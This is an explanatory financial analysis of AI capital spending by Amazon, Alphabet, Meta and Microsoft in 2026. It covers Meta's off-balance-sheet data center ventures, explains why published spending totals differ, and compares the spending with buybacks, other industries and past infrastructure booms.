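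By October, Meta acknowledged that Muse, its new AI product, takes a lot of computing power to run, but expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, Platformonomics reports. Meta's forecast that Muse will become profitable depends on revenue growth as well as lower costs.

Meta may also start selling computing power. Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026, that the company was building a cloud business for its excess AI capacity (Stanciuc, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, 2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10%, while shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that supply Meta, fell 10.8% and 12.4% (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

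These were still plans, and Meta remained a large buyer of other companies' cloud capacity. In his statement with the October results, Zuckerberg named the launch of Muse and its model Muse Wonder as milestones and did not mention cloud sales (Meta, 2026).

### Hyperion: a $27 billion data center owned by a separate company

Hyperion is a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop and own the campus. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and each side pays the same share of the estimated $27 billion development cost. Meta manages the construction and the property.

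Meta will rent the campus from 2029. Each lease initially runs for four years, and Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total. It has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent for the initial terms, or roughly $3 billion a year.

Meta can leave after four years, which is a risk for investors who have paid for buildings meant to last decades. Meta therefore guarantees a minimum value for the campus, starting at about $28 billion and falling over time. Suppose Meta left when the guaranteed value was $24 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion. Meta would pay the venture the $9 billion difference if the other conditions of the guarantee were met. Meta would pay nothing if the campus were worth more than $24 billion.

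The table shows how the payments affect Meta's capex:

| Payment | Amount | Included in Meta's capex? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl funds' share of development | $21.6 billion | No |
| Meta's share of development | $5.4 billion | Only what Meta spent on the site before the venture |
| Servers that Meta buys for the site | Unknown | Yes |
| Rent for the initial terms | $12.3 billion | Not if the leases are operating leases |
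| Payment under the guarantee | Up to about $28 billion | No |

Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's 20% share would appear in its capex. Meta records its stake, worth $2.4 billion in March 2026, as an investment in another company rather than as property, so cash it adds to the venture should stay out of capex. Meta had already counted the land and unfinished buildings it contributed at the start as capex when it paid for them.

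The servers are probably the largest cost. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections. If servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of the total, as at Alphabet, Hyperion would need about $50 billion of equipment. The venture would then keep only about a third of the site's total cost out of Meta's capex.

Platformonomics expects Meta to record the rent as an operating expense. The short initial terms suggest that these are operating leases, but they could be finance leases because the accounting test also includes any property value that the tenant guarantees. In that case, Meta would count principal repayments in its capex from 2029.

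### Why Hyperion is not on Meta's balance sheet

Under American accounting rules, a company must include a venture like this in its own accounts if it could gain or lose significantly from the venture and directs the activities that most affect the venture's results. Meta could lose at most about $46 billion, made up of the guarantee, the rent, its investment so far and the money it still has to contribute. That is more than the campus costs to develop, but Meta would lose the full amount only if the property became almost worthless.

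The accounting therefore depends on who directs the venture's most important activities. Meta decided that these were finding new tenants and selling the property, neither of which it controls. If Meta had concluded that it did direct the most important activities, all of the venture's construction spending would have appeared as capex in Meta's cash flow statement.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted this treatment but listed it as a "critical audit matter", according to a news report reposted by Slashdot (2026). Auditors use this label for the hardest and riskiest judgments in an audit. Platformonomics goes too far in writing that the auditor did not entirely agree with Meta.

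Meta's reasoning is more convincing if there is a real chance that the company will leave. If it stays for 20 years, the venture will not need another tenant for most of the buildings' early life, and the construction and maintenance that Meta manages will matter more. Meta can leave early under the four-year leases, but the guarantee could make that very expensive.

### El Paso and the effect on reported capex

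In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. Development will cost about $14 billion. Meta contributes land and other assets, while BlackRock provides cash and arranges debt, according to ANI's *Meta, BlackRock $14B Texas Data Center Campus* (2026). In March, Meta had set aside $1.5 billion of land and unfinished data centers to contribute to a partner, most likely for this project.

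*BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had begun offering investors at least $12 billion of bonds for the campus. A company controlled by BlackRock owes the debt, and Meta will lease the site and record the cost as rent.

Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, with leases starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. If the partners spread construction spending evenly until the leases start, it will come to roughly $15 billion a year while both sites are under construction, or about a tenth of Meta's 2026 guidance. Ordinary leases may have a larger effect on Meta's reported capex, since by March 2026 the company had signed about $183 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers.

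## Why published totals for 2026 range from $635 billion to $710 billion

In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together forecast $490–520 billion of capital spending for the year. Microsoft gave no forecast for calendar 2026 until April, so earlier totals for the four companies relied on estimates of Microsoft's spending, which differed by as much as $45 billion. Some totals also included Oracle or Chinese companies, and later ones used the higher forecasts from April. Published totals therefore range from about $630 billion to $725 billion.

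### Totals for the four companies in February and March

Two of the totals appeared on February 6. Fortune's *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) put the four companies' plans at more than $630 billion. The often-quoted $650 billion comes from Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The Financial Times put the total at $660 billion, according to Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety* (2026). Later that month, Fortune (2026) quoted the investment firm Apollo Global Management's calculation of about $646 billion, presumably for the same companies. On March 31, the Reuters article *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026) gave $635 billion and credited S&P Global.

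None of these articles divides its total into four parts that add up. Subtracting the other three companies' forecasts shows how much each total leaves for Microsoft. The answer depends on which point in Alphabet's and Meta's ranges the writer chose. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Total | Source | Left for Microsoft with low ends | With midpoints | With top ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 630 | Angelo | 140 | 125 | 110 |
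| 635 | S&P Global, in Swift | 145 | 130 | 115 |
| 646 | Apollo, in Fortune | 156 | 141 | 126 |
| 650 | Bloomberg Government | 160 | 145 | 130 |
| 660 | Financial Times, in Oninvest | 170 | 155 | 140 |

Writers could choose from several estimates of Microsoft's capital spending. Analysts expected almost $105 billion for the fiscal year to June 2026, probably excluding finance leases. *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, used $120 billion or more for the same fiscal year. Fitzgerald assumed at least $140 billion for the calendar year. Microsoft's capex for the December quarter was $37.5 billion, or $150 billion annualized.

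Bloomberg's $650 billion cannot rest on the only annual figure for Microsoft in its article, which is the $105 billion. The full text, which Advisor Perspectives republished, gives $200 billion for Amazon, up to $185 billion for Alphabet and up to $135 billion for Meta. Even with these top ends, the sum is $25 billion short:

200 + 185 + 135 + 105 = $625 billion

Bloomberg must therefore have included between $130 billion and $160 billion for Microsoft. The simplest way to match its total is to add $145 billion to the midpoints, but no source confirms that Bloomberg did this. Axios confirms only that Bloomberg calculated the total itself. Bloomberg's 60% growth rate also suggests a higher figure for Microsoft, because it implies a 2025 total that includes the company's finance leases.

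S&P Global's $635 billion total implies $145 billion for Microsoft if the other companies are at the low ends of their ranges, or $115 billion if they are at the top ends. The lower figure is more likely, because S&P Global's separate March total of $495 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also leaves $115 billion for Microsoft if Alphabet is at its midpoint. The 2025 total that Swift quotes for comparison, $383 billion, also supports the lower figure, because it is too low to include all of Microsoft's leases for that calendar year.

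The $635 billion may be an average of analysts' estimates rather than a sum of company forecasts. Swift interviewed the head of research at Visible Alpha, the S&P Global business that collects those estimates. A year earlier, S&P Global's *Assessing the Factors Driving Technology Investments* (2025) gave a total of $274 billion for the same four companies and identified it as the Visible Alpha consensus, or average. If the $635 billion was calculated the same way, combining the companies' own forecasts would reproduce it only by chance.

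Angelo quotes the top of the ranges for Alphabet and Meta, so his total leaves a little over $110 billion for Microsoft. He mentions Microsoft's "growing projections" but gives no number.

The Financial Times's total of $660 billion fits the midpoints of the other companies' forecasts plus $155 billion for Microsoft, or the top ends plus $140 billion. Analysts expected Microsoft to spend about $155 billion in calendar 2026 by the time it published a forecast in April. Another total that circulated, $670 billion, equals the top ends plus four times Microsoft's spending in the December quarter.

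### Oracle as the fifth company

Oracle sells database software and rents out computing power, and it is building data centers for OpenAI under the Stargate project. It spends far less than the other four companies, but including it raised many February totals to about $700 billion.

Two writers list all the parts of their totals. Patience counted $660–690 billion on February 12. On his site Wolf Street, Richter, in *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*, counted about $700 billion the same month. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

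| Company | Patience | Richter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 175–185 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135 |
| Microsoft | 120 | 145–150 |
| Oracle | 50 | 42 |
| Total | 660–690 | 697–712 |
| Total without Oracle | 610–640 | 655–670 |

The two lists use the same forecasts for Amazon and Alphabet. Most of the difference comes from Microsoft, where Patience's figure is for the fiscal year and is $25–30 billion lower. Richter also uses only the top of Meta's range.

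Patience's range, which includes Oracle, starts at $660 billion, the same as the Financial Times's total for four companies. Without Oracle, it would start at $610 billion. A headline that gives only "$660 billion" could refer to either set of companies.

Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its $50 billion forecast covers June 2025 to May 2026, and seven of those twelve months fall in 2025. Patience calls the $50 billion a 136% increase over 2025, while Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026* calls it a 40% rise. The 136% is relative to the roughly $21 billion Oracle spent in its previous fiscal year, and the 40% is probably relative to its earlier forecast of about $35 billion.

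Invezz puts the total for the same five companies at more than $700 billion but gives only a quarterly figure for Microsoft. Subtracting $50 billion for Oracle and the top of each other company's range from that total leaves at least $130 billion for Microsoft.

R&D World also gives a total of about $700 billion, but its explanation is less convincing. It correctly notes that only Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had published forecasts, which add up to $490–520 billion, and attributes the rest to analysts' estimates for Microsoft. That would put Microsoft at $180–210 billion, when it was spending at a rate of $150 billion a year. The total probably includes Oracle, which the explanation omits.

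These totals rarely include Apple. Oninvest puts Apple's capital spending at about $12 billion for a full year, so adding it would change the totals by less than rounding does in some of them.

### The $710 billion total covers eight companies

The $710 billion figure comes from *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), by TrendForce, a market research firm based in Taiwan. Its February 25 total covers eight cloud service providers (CSPs): the four companies, Oracle, and the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

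Adding $50 billion for Oracle to the Financial Times's $660 billion also gives $710 billion, as does taking the midpoint of the four companies' April forecasts. Neither calculation is the source of TrendForce's total, because that total includes three more companies than the first calculation and was published two months before the April forecasts. If a later article gives $710 billion for "Big Tech" without further detail, the figure could be any of the three.

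TrendForce's total is surprisingly low for eight companies, since Richter reached about the same number with five. The firm's figures for Alphabet ($178.3 billion) and Meta ($124.5 billion) are close to the midpoints of their ranges. If it also used $200 billion for Amazon and $50 billion for Oracle, about $157 billion remains for Microsoft and the three Chinese companies. Alibaba's plan alone, which Patience puts at $53 billion over three years, averages almost $18 billion a year, which would leave less than $140 billion for Microsoft.

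Judging by a later forecast, TrendForce was probably counting only Microsoft's cash payments in February, which would have made its total lower. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) described Microsoft's new forecast of $190 billion as growth of about 130%. That implies a 2025 base of about $83 billion, which is what Microsoft paid in cash that year, but the $190 billion includes finance leases. With leases counted in both years, the increase was only 61%.

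The same May release puts Amazon's 2026 capital spending above $230 billion, although Amazon was then forecasting about $200 billion. The release gives Amazon's growth as more than 50%, which fits $200 billion better, because $230 billion would be about 75% more than Amazon's cash purchases in 2025.

### The April forecasts and the Financial Times's $725 billion

Microsoft's April forecast removed most of the guesswork. With updated ranges from Alphabet and Meta, the four companies' plans now added up to $695–725 billion, and the Financial Times used the top end. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) lists the parts, which confirms the reconstruction:

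200 (Amazon) + 190 (Alphabet) + 145 (Meta) + 190 (Microsoft) = $725 billion

Others described the same forecasts with rounder numbers. Sharon Goldman's April 30 article in Fortune had "nearly $700 billion" in its headline, which fits the low end, though she wrote that spending could surpass that amount. A Reuters podcast reported that the total had topped $700 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026). Another April 30 headline in Fortune gave $665 billion, which matches the top of the February ranges plus $145 billion for Microsoft. That figure was probably out of date within hours of the companies' announcements.

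The Decoder gives the Financial Times's February estimate as $610 billion, but Oninvest gives it as $660 billion. The lower figure equals the sum of the low ends of the February ranges plus $120 billion for Microsoft. The newspaper's estimate later rose to $725 billion, an increase of $115 billion or $65 billion depending on which report is right.

The Decoder also gives two totals for 2025. The total in its text is $410 billion, which makes the planned increase 77%. The 2025 column in its table adds up to $360 billion, which makes the increase 101%. The table lists only $65 billion for Microsoft, probably its cash payments in fiscal 2025. Comparing this with $190 billion for calendar 2026, which includes leases, makes Microsoft's spending appear to grow by 192%, about three times the actual rate. The $359 billion total for 2025 that Axios took from Bloomberg probably comes from similar company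 figures.

The $725 billion still falls within the range of the October forecasts, but those leave out the leases that Microsoft reclassified in July.

### How much each choice changes the total

Five choices account for most of the differences between totals. The table gives an example of how far each one can move the result, in billions of dollars:

| Choice | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
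| Companies included | With or without Oracle, February | 42–50 |
| Point in the range | Low or top ends, February | 30 |
| Microsoft's year and leases | $105 billion (fiscal year, probably without leases) or $150 billion (December quarter times four) | 45 |
| Date of the forecasts | February ($650 billion) or the April midpoint ($710 billion) | 60 |
| All capex or AI only | $650 billion or 75% of it | about 160 |

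The differences can't be added together because some overlap. Replacing an estimate for Microsoft with the company's own forecast accounts for $45 billion of the $60 billion increase between February and April. The first four choices alone can produce totals from $595 billion to $775 billion. The lower total counts four companies at the low ends of the February ranges, with $105 billion for Microsoft. The higher total counts five companies at the top ends of the April ranges, with $50 billion for Oracle.

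TrendForce's forecasts show most clearly how the publication date affects the total, because they all come from one firm. In October 2025, TrendForce forecast more than $520 billion for 2026 (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025). Less than a month later, after the companies had reported their results, it raised the forecast to more than $600 billion (*CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026*, 2025). By August 2026 it expected more than $886.7 billion (*AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). The latest revision, on October 14, was to $957 billion (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

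| Date of TrendForce's forecast | Companies | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | more than $520 billion |
| November 2025 | 8 | more than $600 billion |
| February 2026 | 8 | more than $710 billion |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830 billion |
| August 2026 | 9 | more than $886.7 billion |
| October 2026 | 9 | more than $957 billion |

The ninth company is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Patience put its 2026 plan at about $23 billion, so adding it accounts for only a small part of the $120 billion increase between February and May.

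An article can also be newer than the forecasts it cites. Swift's article appeared at the end of March, but its $635 billion total reflects plans made before war broke out in Iran. The article raised the possibility that high energy prices would force the companies to cut those plans. A month later, Alphabet and Meta raised their forecasts.

Counting only AI spending would change the totals most, but this adjustment has the weakest evidence. In December 2025, the IEEE Communications Society linked about 75% of a $600 billion forecast for five companies, or $450 billion, to AI (IEEE ComSoc, 2025). The same share of Bloomberg's total would be about $490 billion. The companies don't publish the figures needed to check that share. Angelo, Invezz and The Decoder describe their full totals as AI spending, although Amazon's part includes warehouses and satellites.

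### Reading a total, and the forecasts for 2027

A reader can check most totals in a few minutes:

1. Find out which companies the total covers, and subtract any that the other total leaves out.
2. Check whether it covers one year or several.
3. Find the company forecasts in force on the date of the estimate, then add up the low ends and the top ends.
4. Check whether Microsoft's part is for the calendar year and includes finance leases.
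5. If the article gives a growth rate, divide the total by one plus that rate to find the earlier year's total. Check that it covers the same companies and the same kinds of spending.
6. Treat the total as all capital spending unless the source explains how it separated out AI.

The third step doesn't work for 2027, because the companies have promised higher spending without giving a combined figure or enough numbers to calculate one. Every total for that year is an outside estimate. The forecasts below predate the October results:

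| Forecaster | Date | Companies | Capital spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street analysts (average) | September 2026 | 5 | $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | 5 | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | 6 | more than $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | 9 | about $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | 9 | $1.53 trillion |

الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reported the first two figures from a note by Goldman Sachs strategists on the five largest American hyperscalers. The fifth company is presumably Oracle. Subtracting $50 billion for Oracle from the analysts' average leaves about $1.05 trillion, in line with forecasts of just over $1 trillion for the other four companies. The bank expects spending to grow by more than half, which implies a 2026 total of less than $800 billion.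 That fits the four companies' July forecasts plus about $50 billion for Oracle.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX, which runs AI data centers as well as launching rockets. The $1.3 trillion in the title must be for 2027 alone, because the four companies' spending in 2026 and the analysts' average for 2027 already total about $1.8 trillion. S&P's other businesses count different companies. S&P Global Market Intelligence, for example, covers five and cites analysts' estimates of $5.3 trillion through 2030, according to CFO Dive. If that covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $1.06 trillion a year, slightly less than analysts expect for 2027 alone. Together, the estimates would imply little growth after 2027, though analysts may have made them at different times.

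TrendForce's 2027 forecast of $1.531 trillion (东方财富网, *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元*, 2026) is about $330 billion more than Goldman Sachs's. Much of the gap comes from the four Chinese companies in TrendForce's total. In August, TrendForce attributed nearly 90% of the nine companies' 2026 spending to the five American ones. If that share also holds in 2027, the American companies account for just under $1.38 trillion, and the gap shrinks to less than $180 billion. On the same assumption, TrendForce's August forecast for 2027 implies just under $1.17 trillion for the five American companies, slightly less than Goldman Sachs expected in September.

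TrendForce also starts from a higher total for 2026. Taking 90% of its $957 billion and subtracting $50 billion for Oracle leaves about $810 billion for the four companies, $70–90 billion more than the companies themselves forecast two weeks later. TrendForce expects either that they will exceed their own forecasts or that Oracle will spend far more than $50 billion. If the four companies spent $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of their October forecasts, and then increased spending at TrendForce's rate of 60%, they would spend about $1.17 trillion in 2027.

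In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in capital spending in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which added about $95 billion to the total. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) attributes the increase to higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for advance payment. Higher prices raise spending without adding equipment, and advance payments move spending to an earlier year. The extra $95 billion is therefore weak evidence that the companies will build more data centers than TrendForce expected in August.

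## How the spending compares with other industries, buybacks and past booms

On February 6, 2026, Bloomberg called the four companies' plans to spend about $650 billion that year "a boom without a parallel this century". It looked for comparisons in the 1990s telecommunications bubble, the 19th-century railroads, the interstate highways and the New Deal relief programs. No other small group of companies has spent as much this century. But the American housing boom of the 2000s and railroad construction at its peak in the 1870s each took up a larger share of the economy.

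### Testing Bloomberg's claims

The claim about the combined total holds if it refers to companies. The closest parallel this century is the $416 billion, including leases, that the same four companies spent a year earlier. According to Platformonomics, even Meta, the smallest spender of the four, is tens of billions of dollars ahead of the oil company Saudi Aramco, the chipmaker TSMC, and the three big American telephone companies combined. This is true if Meta is compared separately with Aramco, with TSMC, and with the three telephone companies as a group, but all five companies together spent roughly twice as much as Meta in 2025.

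The claim is false if it refers to investment in general, because housing investment in the United States was once a larger share of the economy. It reached 6.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, in early 2006, according to Apollo. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.3% of GDP. The small number of companies making the decisions is unprecedented, though. Millions of households and thousands of builders took part in the housing boom.

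Bloomberg wrote that the plans would set a ten-year record for capital spending by any single company. Amazon had just set the existing record, spending $131.8 billion in 2025. Amazon's and Alphabet's plans were far above that, but Meta's exceeded it only at the top of its range, and analysts expected Microsoft to spend $105 billion, well below the record. By October, all four companies were forecasting more than $131.8 billion.

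Bloomberg's data may leave out companies without listed shares. The largest of these is probably State Grid, China's state-owned electricity network, which planned to invest more than 650 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in 2025. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than that too.

The third claim was that each company's plan would come near or exceed its spending over the previous three years combined. The table tests this against 2023–2025, using cash purchases for Amazon and the companies' own definitions for the rest. Microsoft's February figure is Fitzgerald's minimum estimate. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

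| Company | Spent in 2023–2025 | February plan for 2026 | Share of the three years | October plan for 2026 | Share of the three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 268 | 200 | 75% | 220 | 82% |
| Alphabet | 176 | 175–185 | 99–105% | 195–205 | 111–116% |
| Meta | 140 | 115–135 | 82–97% | 135–145 | 97–104% |
| Microsoft | 235 | 140 | 60% | 170 | 72% |

The claim was right about Alphabet and roughly right about Meta. Amazon's plan fell short by a quarter. Amazon spent $206 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, by the definition it uses for its forecasts. Microsoft fell short by more, and the claim still fails if its spending is measured by cash payments and fiscal years. On that basis, Microsoft spent about $137 billion in the three fiscal years to June 2025, and the $105 billion expected for fiscal 2026 was 77% of that.

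Bloomberg may have compared the plans with spending in the three years to 2024. Amazon's purchases totaled $199 billion, almost exactly the amount in its February plan. Alphabet spent $116 billion and Meta $99 billion, both well below their plans, and Microsoft paid about $96 billion in the three fiscal years to June 2024. On this basis, all four plans match or exceed the earlier spending. The ten-year record would also hold for each company, because the highest annual total for a listed company before 2025 was Amazon's $83.0 billion in 2024. But this comparison leaves out 2025, when the companies spent about three quarters as much as in the previous three years combined.

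### Carmakers, oil majors and Bloomberg's 21 companies

Bloomberg compared the $650 billion with the expected spending of 21 other American companies. They include the largest carmakers, construction equipment manufacturers, railroads, defense contractors, wireless carriers and parcel carriers. Exxon Mobil, Intel, Walmart and the companies that General Electric split into are also on the list. Analysts expected the 21 to spend $180 billion together in 2026:

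$650 billion ÷ $180 billion = 3.6

The four technology companies planned to spend an average of $163 billion each, 19 times the average for the 21 companies. Amazon's plan alone exceeded the 21 companies' combined total, and the midpoint of Alphabet's range equaled it. The October forecasts raise the four companies' combined spending to about four times that of the 21, assuming the 21 kept to the February estimates.

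The ratio depends heavily on which companies are on the list. The list includes defense contractors, which need little equipment for their size, but no electric utilities, which are among the heaviest investors in the country. Investor-owned utilities in the United States spent more than $170 billion in 2024, according to their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute. That is nearly as much as analysts expected all 21 companies to spend.

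Comparisons with single industries are easier to interpret. The table uses cash spending from the companies' annual reports. The carmakers are General Motors, Ford and Tesla, and the oil majors are Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and TotalEnergies. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Group | 2019 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US carmakers | 17 | 31 | 86% |
| Five oil majors | 89 | 91 | 2% |
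| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 69 | 228 | 230% |

In 2019 the oil majors spent about $20 billion more than the four technology companies. In 2024 the technology companies spent two and a half times as much as the oil majors, whose spending had barely changed.

The October plans for 2026 are about eight times what the oil majors spent in 2024 and 24 times what the carmakers spent. The carmaker ratio is already out of date because Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would spend more than $20 billion that year. If General Motors and Ford spent the same as in 2024, the ratio would fall to about 18.

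The four companies also invest more relative to their sales. In 2024 Exxon Mobil spent 7% of its revenue on capital projects, General Motors 6% and Ford 5%. Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, spent 15% and 24%, and by the third quarter of 2026 those figures had risen to 40% and 54%. This measure understates how capital-intensive the oil companies and carmakers are, because much of their revenue only covers crude oil and parts that they buy from others.

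### Share buybacks

A company with spare cash can invest it or buy back its own shares. Shareholders who sell receive cash, and those who keep their shares own a larger part of the company. If a company earns $1 billion a year and buys back 5 million of its 100 million shares, its earnings per share rise from $10 to $10.53, though its total profit is the same.

The large American companies in the S&P 500 spent a record $983.8 billion on buybacks in 2025 and $714.6 billion on dividends, according to *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026* (Watts, 2026). Watts works for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which maintains the index. The firm's *S&P 500 Q4 2024 Buybacks Increase 7.4%* (2025) puts buybacks at $942.5 billion in 2024 and $795.2 billion in 2023.

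The 2025 total is a record for a calendar year, but S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) counted more, $1.020 trillion, for the twelve months to September 2025. The calendar-year total is lower because companies bought back only about $207 billion of shares in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $243.2 billion in the same quarter of 2024.

The table sets the four companies' capital spending, including finance leases, against buybacks by the whole index. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

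| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | S&P 500 buybacks | Capital spending as a share of buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89 | 729 | 12% |
| 2023 | 155 | 795 | 19% |
| 2024 | 251 | 943 | 27% |
| 2025 | 416 | 984 | 42% |
| 2026 | 720–740 (October guidance) | more than 1,000 (forecast) | less than 74% |

The buyback forecast for 2026 comes from Goldman Sachs, as the Miami Herald reported. *Equity Buybacks* (2026), from the investment firm Neuberger, puts buybacks at $1.10 trillion in the twelve months to June 2026. If buybacks for calendar 2026 match that total, the ratio will be about 66%. Neuberger uses Bloomberg's data, so its total is not directly comparable with the S&P series.

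Some published buyback totals are much higher because they are based on announcements. In May, a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported $665 billion of planned buybacks in the first four months of the year and an expected $1.55 trillion for all of 2026. A company may take years to complete a buyback it has authorized, or may never complete it.

S&P 500 companies spent about $8 on their own shares for every dollar the four companies invested in 2019, and $2.40 in 2025. The drop understates the shift away from buybacks, because higher share prices have raised the cost of buying back the same fraction of a company. Buybacks had fallen to their lowest share of market value since late 2023, even as they set a record in dollars, according to Bank of America research cited in a commentary by the data provider Wall Street Horizon that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished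 in June.

Neuberger found that cuts to buybacks were concentrated among the companies spending most on AI, while banks and other financial companies increased their buybacks to a record $287 billion. The figures don't show that AI investment has replaced buybacks across the market. Goldman Sachs suggested something like this in September 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), it found that S&P 500 capital spending had jumped 24% in the second quarter while buybacks, which normally grow by about 20% a year, had stopped growing. Over the following year, however, capital spending grew even faster and buybacks reached a new high.

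The ratio also compares two uses of money that aren't equivalent. A buyback gives cash to shareholders, who can invest it elsewhere, and leaves the company with no new asset. A data center is a new asset, but it has to earn back its cost before the equipment wears out. Companies can borrow for either, so an extra dollar of capital spending doesn't have to reduce payouts by a dollar. And the buyback total covers the whole index, including the four companies.

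### Share of all S&P 500 capital spending

According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028.

The five companies' share of the index's capital spending rose because their spending grew much faster than everyone else's. The five spent about $97 billion in cash in 2020, which implies roughly $750 billion for the whole index and $650 billion for the other companies. In 2025 they spent about $400 billion, which implies $1.3–1.4 trillion for the index and somewhat more than $900 billion for the others. Over those five years, without adjusting for inflation, the five companies' spending roughly quadrupled, while the other companies' spending rose by a little less than half.

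S&P Global also compares capital spending with depreciation. A high ratio means companies are adding equipment much faster than their existing equipment is wearing out. In the current cycle, the ratio has exceeded its earlier peaks, including the one during the dot-com boom around 2000. Depreciation lags behind purchases, so the ratio rises when spending accelerates and falls later even if companies keep spending at the same level.

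### Railroads, highways and the telecom boom

Historical comparisons depend on how the amounts are adjusted. Unadjusted dollars make almost any modern project look larger than an old one. Adjusting for inflation shows the spending at today's prices, and dividing by GDP shows it as a share of the economy's output at the time.

The telecom boom is the easiest to calculate. American telecommunications companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Consumer prices rose by about 87% between 2000 and 2025, and American GDP in 2000 was about $10.25 trillion:

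$121 billion × 1.87 = $226 billion in 2025 dollars

$121 billion ÷ $10.25 trillion = 1.2% of GDP

These figures for the boom come from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, which also covers railroads and interstate highways. The table below uses his estimates for roads. His figure for AI, $500 billion in 2024, is about twice what the four companies spent that year, so the table uses the companies' own spending instead.

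According to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed in Fortune (2026), the American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP.

The table also includes an estimate of AI investment located in the United States, from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The 2026 amounts in 2025 dollars assume 3% inflation. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

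| Build-out | Year | Dollars of the time | 2025 dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | early 1870s | 0.4 | about 10 | nearly 5% |
| Interstate highways only | 1964 | 2.9 | 30 | 0.4% |
| All roads (probably) | 1964 | 13.7 | 142 | 2.0% |
| Telecom | 2000 | 121 | 226 | 1.2% |
| The four companies | 2025 | 416 | 416 | 1.4% |
| The four companies, October guidance | 2026 | 730 | 710 | 2.3% |
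| AI investment in the United States | 2026 | 581 | 565 | 1.8% |

Even after adjusting for inflation, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is larger than in any of the earlier booms, at about three times the telecom peak and 70 times the railroad peak. But as a share of GDP, railroad spending was the largest by a wide margin, because the American economy of the early 1870s produced only about $8 billion a year. Telecom spending was higher than road spending in 2025 dollars but lower as a share of GDP.

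The highways' ranking depends on whether the total includes all road spending or only the interstates. Tunguz labels the $142 billion "Interstate Highways", but 2% of GDP in 1964 was $13.7 billion, far more than the interstates cost that year. Congress authorized $2.6 billion for them in 1964, and the federal government paid about 90% of the cost, which implies a total of roughly $2.9 billion. The $13.7 billion probably covers all federal, state and local road spending. As a share of GDP, the four companies' plans are slightly larger than that broader total and more than five times as large as the interstate program alone.

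Estimates for the railroads also vary. Tunguz puts the peak at 6.0% of GDP and $18 billion in 2025 dollars. A Bloomberg Opinion column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025) also gives 6%, citing the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. Historians have had to reconstruct GDP for the 1870s, so a difference of a percentage point is not surprising. The railroads rank first by share of GDP on any of these estimates.

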